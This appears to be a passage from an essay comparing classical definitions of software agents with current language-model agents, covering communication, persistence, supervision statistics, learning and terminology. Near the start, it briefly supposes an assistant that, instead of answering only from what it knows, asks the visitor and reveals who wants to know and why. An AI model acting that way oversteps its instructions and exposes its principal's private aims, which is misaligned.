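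Current agents can also write to each other in English, which is more flexible but leaves more room for misunderstanding. Dignum and Dignum imagine someone who wants to avoid a visitor and has a personal assistant ask the host's assistant when the visitor will arrive. The host's assistant is supposed to answer only if it already knows, but it might instead ask the visitor and explain who wants to know and why. The older languages had separate types of request for asking what an agent already knows and asking it to find out. An English sentence can make the same distinction, but the receiving model is not guaranteed to follow it.

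Build C emails suppliers and asks the clerk questions, so it easily meets Wooldridge and Jennings's condition, which requires only some kind of communication language.

### Persistence and human intervention

Franklin and Graesser required an agent to keep acting over time. The best figures on how long agents run come from Anthropic, which timed Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, possibly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. In a later study, Anthropic found that a typical session had about four turns and that each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes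 more than a hundred.

People supervised differently as they gained experience.

| What Anthropic measured | Newer users or earlier period | Experienced users or later period |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude needs no approval for its actions | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

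The first two rows are compatible because someone who approves every action has little reason to interrupt. Experienced users seem to let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Claude also stops to ask for clarification, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

These run times are much shorter than a better-known figure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That figure measures how hard the tasks are, and a model may finish them much faster than a person would. The estimate is also less certain for very long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, only 31 were eight hours or longer.

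Anthropic's figures probably understate how long agents can run today, because they exclude unattended work like Holloran's and predate the newest models. Even so, the short median suggests that duration is a poor test of whether a system is an agent. Build A might need ten minutes to get through a large mailbox, but that wouldn't make it more of an agent than a coding system that takes ten actions in 45 seconds and uses each result to choose the next action.

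Sticking to a task matters more, and here the older designs had an advantage. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) system stores its commitments explicitly, along with rules for dropping them. Dignum and Dignum give the example of a flight-booking program that gives up once it has searched all the sensible routes, so it never tries to send someone from Amsterdam to Paris through Rome. Build C's commitment to pay the printer exists only as text in its history. If the harness shortened that history to save money, the commitment could disappear.

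### Whose agenda?

Franklin and Graesser let a designer supply an agent's agenda, so the instruction to grow a business would count as one. A goal like this is easy to replace. If the experimenters had typed "close this business down in an orderly way", the same model would presumably have started doing that instead.

Training gives a model tendencies that don't depend on the operator's instruction. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. If build C runs on Claude and asks the printer which order a letter refers to, this training may be part of the reason, even though the instruction never mentions questions. A tester could separate the effect of training from that of the instruction by giving build C the same hundred unclear letters under two different instructions, then repeating the test with a different model. If the habit persists when the instruction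 changes but disappears when the model changes, it probably comes from training.

The distinction matters when the operator and the developer want different things. An operator who tells build C never to bother the clerk with questions is working against a habit the developer deliberately built in. Such habits are perhaps the closest current systems come to the motivations that Luck and d'Inverno required of an autonomous agent. But a system can tend to ask questions without desiring anything, and showing that this tendency serves a goal would require further experiments, such as the causal test.

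### Three kinds of learning

Few classical definitions require an agent to learn, although Russell and Norvig's idea of autonomy depends on a system's own experience. The 2026 textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* is stricter than most of these definitions because it defines agents as systems that use feedback from the world to adapt their action policy.

Whether current systems qualify depends on where the change happens. Suppose build C detects that the printing firm puts its order numbers in its attachment names.

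- Within one context, the discovery stays in the history, and the model can use it for the rest of the run. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe this kind of learning as temporary.
- In stored memory, the discovery goes into a file of notes and is still available next month.
- In the weights, further training changes the model itself, so the lesson no longer has to appear in the text.

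Arunkumar and colleagues' equations show how a system can adapt while its weights stay fixed. At step *t*, the memory is

*M*ₜ = μ(*M*ₜ₋₁, *O*ₜ, *Z*ₜ₋₁, *E*ₜ₋₁)

where *O* is what the system has just observed, *Z* is its earlier reasoning, *E* is the result of its last action, and μ is the rule for combining them with the old memory. The model then chooses an action with probabilities that depend on its new reasoning, this memory and its weights. If the memory changes, the choice can change too.

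Many systems have had little memory beyond a single run. *Agentic AI Frameworks* (Derouiche, Brahmi and Mazeni, 2025) compared eleven software kits for building agents, mostly from their documentation. Nine supported short-term memory, but only six supported long-term memory. Without long-term memory, build C would trust a supplier that had cheated the company the month before. By Russell and Norvig's standard, such a system gains some autonomy during each run and loses it when the run ends.

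### Old ideas under a new name

In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025), Botti, a researcher in multi-agent systems, argues that the classical definition covers current systems. In Botti's view, "agentic AI" usually refers to what researchers have long called an intelligent agent, or to several of them working together, so "agentic AI agents" means "agent-like AI agents". Botti cites an example IBM used to explain agentic AI, a smart home in which a central system coordinates separate agents for the thermostat, lights and appliances. Researchers have studied such arrangements for decades as multi-agent systems.

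Botti's concern is partly that developers who think they have invented something new may not look up earlier work on coordination, negotiation and trust, and may repeat old mistakes. When several language models get stuck asking each other questions, for instance, older research on coordination could help explain why.

Botti doesn't deny that language models have changed what agents can do. An older BDI program could only choose from a fixed library of plans, while a language model can take an unfamiliar instruction and break it into steps. But the classical definitions never specified how an agent must choose its actions, so programs built from hand-written rules and programs built around a language model can both meet them.

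This is a convincing point about the definition, but it does less to show that the definition is useful. Franklin and Graesser's version also covers a thermostat, and someone who has to test build C learns very little from being told that it belongs in the same class.

### The case for a new definition

Derouiche and colleagues conclude that the term "agent" may need a new definition. They propose defining it as "an autonomous and collaborative entity, equipped with reasoning and communication capabilities" that can interpret context, use tools and adapt through memory and interaction. Arunkumar and colleagues similarly treat agents built on language models as a third paradigm, after systems that followed symbolic rules and systems that learned by trial and error.

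Two differences lend this view some support. First, people can now state a goal in ordinary language. The finance manager could add "and stop paying anyone who bills us twice", and build C would have a new aim that no programmer had written into it. Second, the set of tools is open-ended, because a model can learn to use a new tool from a description in its prompt, as Sander and colleagues note. In Bottleneck Labs' experiment, 908 of the 1,129 tool calls went to a shell, an interface through which a program can run almost any other program. A reader could therefore learn little about what that system could do from a list of its tools.

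However, these differences are from older systems, not from the classical definition. Derouiche and colleagues describe traditional agents as suited to predictable environments, but Maes's 1995 definition required a complex and dynamic one. That older programs fell short of the definition is hardly a reason to replace it. Similarly, the invention of the aeroplane called for new safety rules but not a new definition of "vehicle".

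The proposed replacements have problems too. If "collaborative" means working with other agents, Derouiche and colleagues' definition leaves out build C when it works alone. Osmond and Jego's definition, assembled from six developers' documentation, requires an agent to operate within prescribed instructions and guardrails, so it would exclude a system that broke its limits, as the Australian guidance would. Engineers are also reducing the open-endedness meant to justify a new definition. Arunkumar and colleagues report a major shift towards designs in which developers specify the possible transitions between steps and models make only local decisions. Such designs have more in common with build B.

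### Should some products lose the name?

Dignum and Dignum, who also come from multi-agent research, hold current systems to a higher standard than Botti does. They list ten concepts from their field, including explicit beliefs and intentions, negotiation, social norms and trust. They judge that current systems have four of these in a weak form and mostly lack the other six. They argue that agency emerges only in relation to others, and that without this social side the word "agentic" is a "misnomer".

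Dignum and Dignum's list is a good guide to what can go wrong when agents from different companies deal with each other, but a poor test of whether something is an agent, because the classical definitions didn't require most of it. Wooldridge and Jennings's weak notion has no conditions about voting or reputation, and a bacterium passes Franklin and Graesser's test without any social norms. Dignum and Dignum mainly want developers to add the missing parts, perhaps by starting with a traditional agent and letting a language model handle the practical details.

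*Validity Is What You Need* (2025) makes a more modest complaint that is easier to defend, calling the industry's idea of agency "watered down" compared with its use in other scientific literature. OpenAI's calendar extractor turns a sentence into structured data and stops. It shows no initiative and doesn't persist, so it fails both Wooldridge and Jennings's definition and Franklin and Graesser's. A buyer who was sold it as an agent in the classical sense could fairly complain, but the vendor could cite Russell and Norvig's definition, which is broad enough to include a calculator. Whether a product fails the classical definition therefore depends on which definition the speaker means.

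### "AI agents" and "agentic AI"

Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025), in *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*, tried to reduce the confusion by giving the two phrases different meanings. They used "AI agent" for a single system that performs a specific task, usually with tools, and "agentic AI" for several specialised agents that divide up a larger goal, share memory and coordinate their work. Their example was again a smart home, in which a thermostat that holds a set temperature is an AI agent, while a network of agents that forecasts the weather, tracks energy prices and cools the house before prices rise is agentic AI.

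The distinction could help an engineer, since a group of agents can fail in ways that a single one can't. But Sapkota and colleagues don't apply it consistently. They describe AI agents as driven by language and image models, which an ordinary thermostat doesn't contain. One of their tables gives AI agents a "single-step" planning horizon, though elsewhere they say these agents carry out multi-step workflows. They also name MetaGPT as a way to build AI agents, while Derouiche and colleagues describe it as simulating a software team in which each agent has a different role.

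Some later papers adopt the split. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) follows it, and *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) repeats both definitions but notes that "agency" has a different meaning in philosophy. Others use the same two terms for a different distinction. In *Agentic AI Systems in Electrical Power Systems Engineering* (2025), agentic AI has more autonomy than an AI agent and plans more independently. In *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025), agentic AI is the overall framework and an AI agent is a component within it. Singapore's definition, quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), describes agentic AI as "using AI agents" but doesn't specify how many.

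Many authors don't distinguish between AI agents and agentic AI. Arunkumar and colleagues include single-loop systems in agentic AI. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026) associates agentic AI's early breakthroughs with AutoGPT, which Sapkota and colleagues had used as an example of an AI agent. Dignum and Dignum cite Sapkota and colleagues as treating agency as a property of individuals, although Sapkota and colleagues' definition of agentic AI depends on collaboration.

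The inconsistency could matter in regulation. Osmond and Jego report that the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, reserves "agentic AI" for systems that coordinate several agents. A rule based on that wording would cover build C if an engineer split it into one agent that reads letters and another that pays, but not if a single model did both jobs with the same access to the bank account. Osmond and Jego reasonably object that one model with tools can already create the risks such rules are meant to address.

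The number of agents is not among the classical conditions in any case. The table compares those conditions with current systems.

| Property | What the classical authors required | What current systems do | Kind, degree or wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Operation without direct intervention, and some control over actions (Wooldridge and Jennings) | Choose most of their own steps, while people set most of the aims and often supervise | Degree |
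| Reactivity | A timely response to changes in the environment (Wooldridge and Jennings) | Respond to each tool result, but notice other events only if they check or the harness reports them | Degree |
| Initiative | Action towards goals, beyond responding to events (Wooldridge and Jennings) | Work out their own steps once a prompt or timer has started them | Degree |
| Social ability | Some kind of communication language (Wooldridge and Jennings) | Use ordinary language as well as formal protocols | Kind: the meaning of a message is no longer fixed in advance |
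| Persistence | Continued action over time (Franklin and Graesser) | Mostly work in short turns, though some run for a day or restart on a schedule | Degree |
| Own agenda | An agenda, which a designer may supply (Franklin and Graesser) | Pursue goals from a prompt and show tendencies from training | Kind: a user can supply a new goal in a sentence |
| Learning | Optional for most; part of autonomy for Russell and Norvig | Adapt within a run, sometimes keep notes, and change their weights only through further training | Wording: it depends which change counts as learning |
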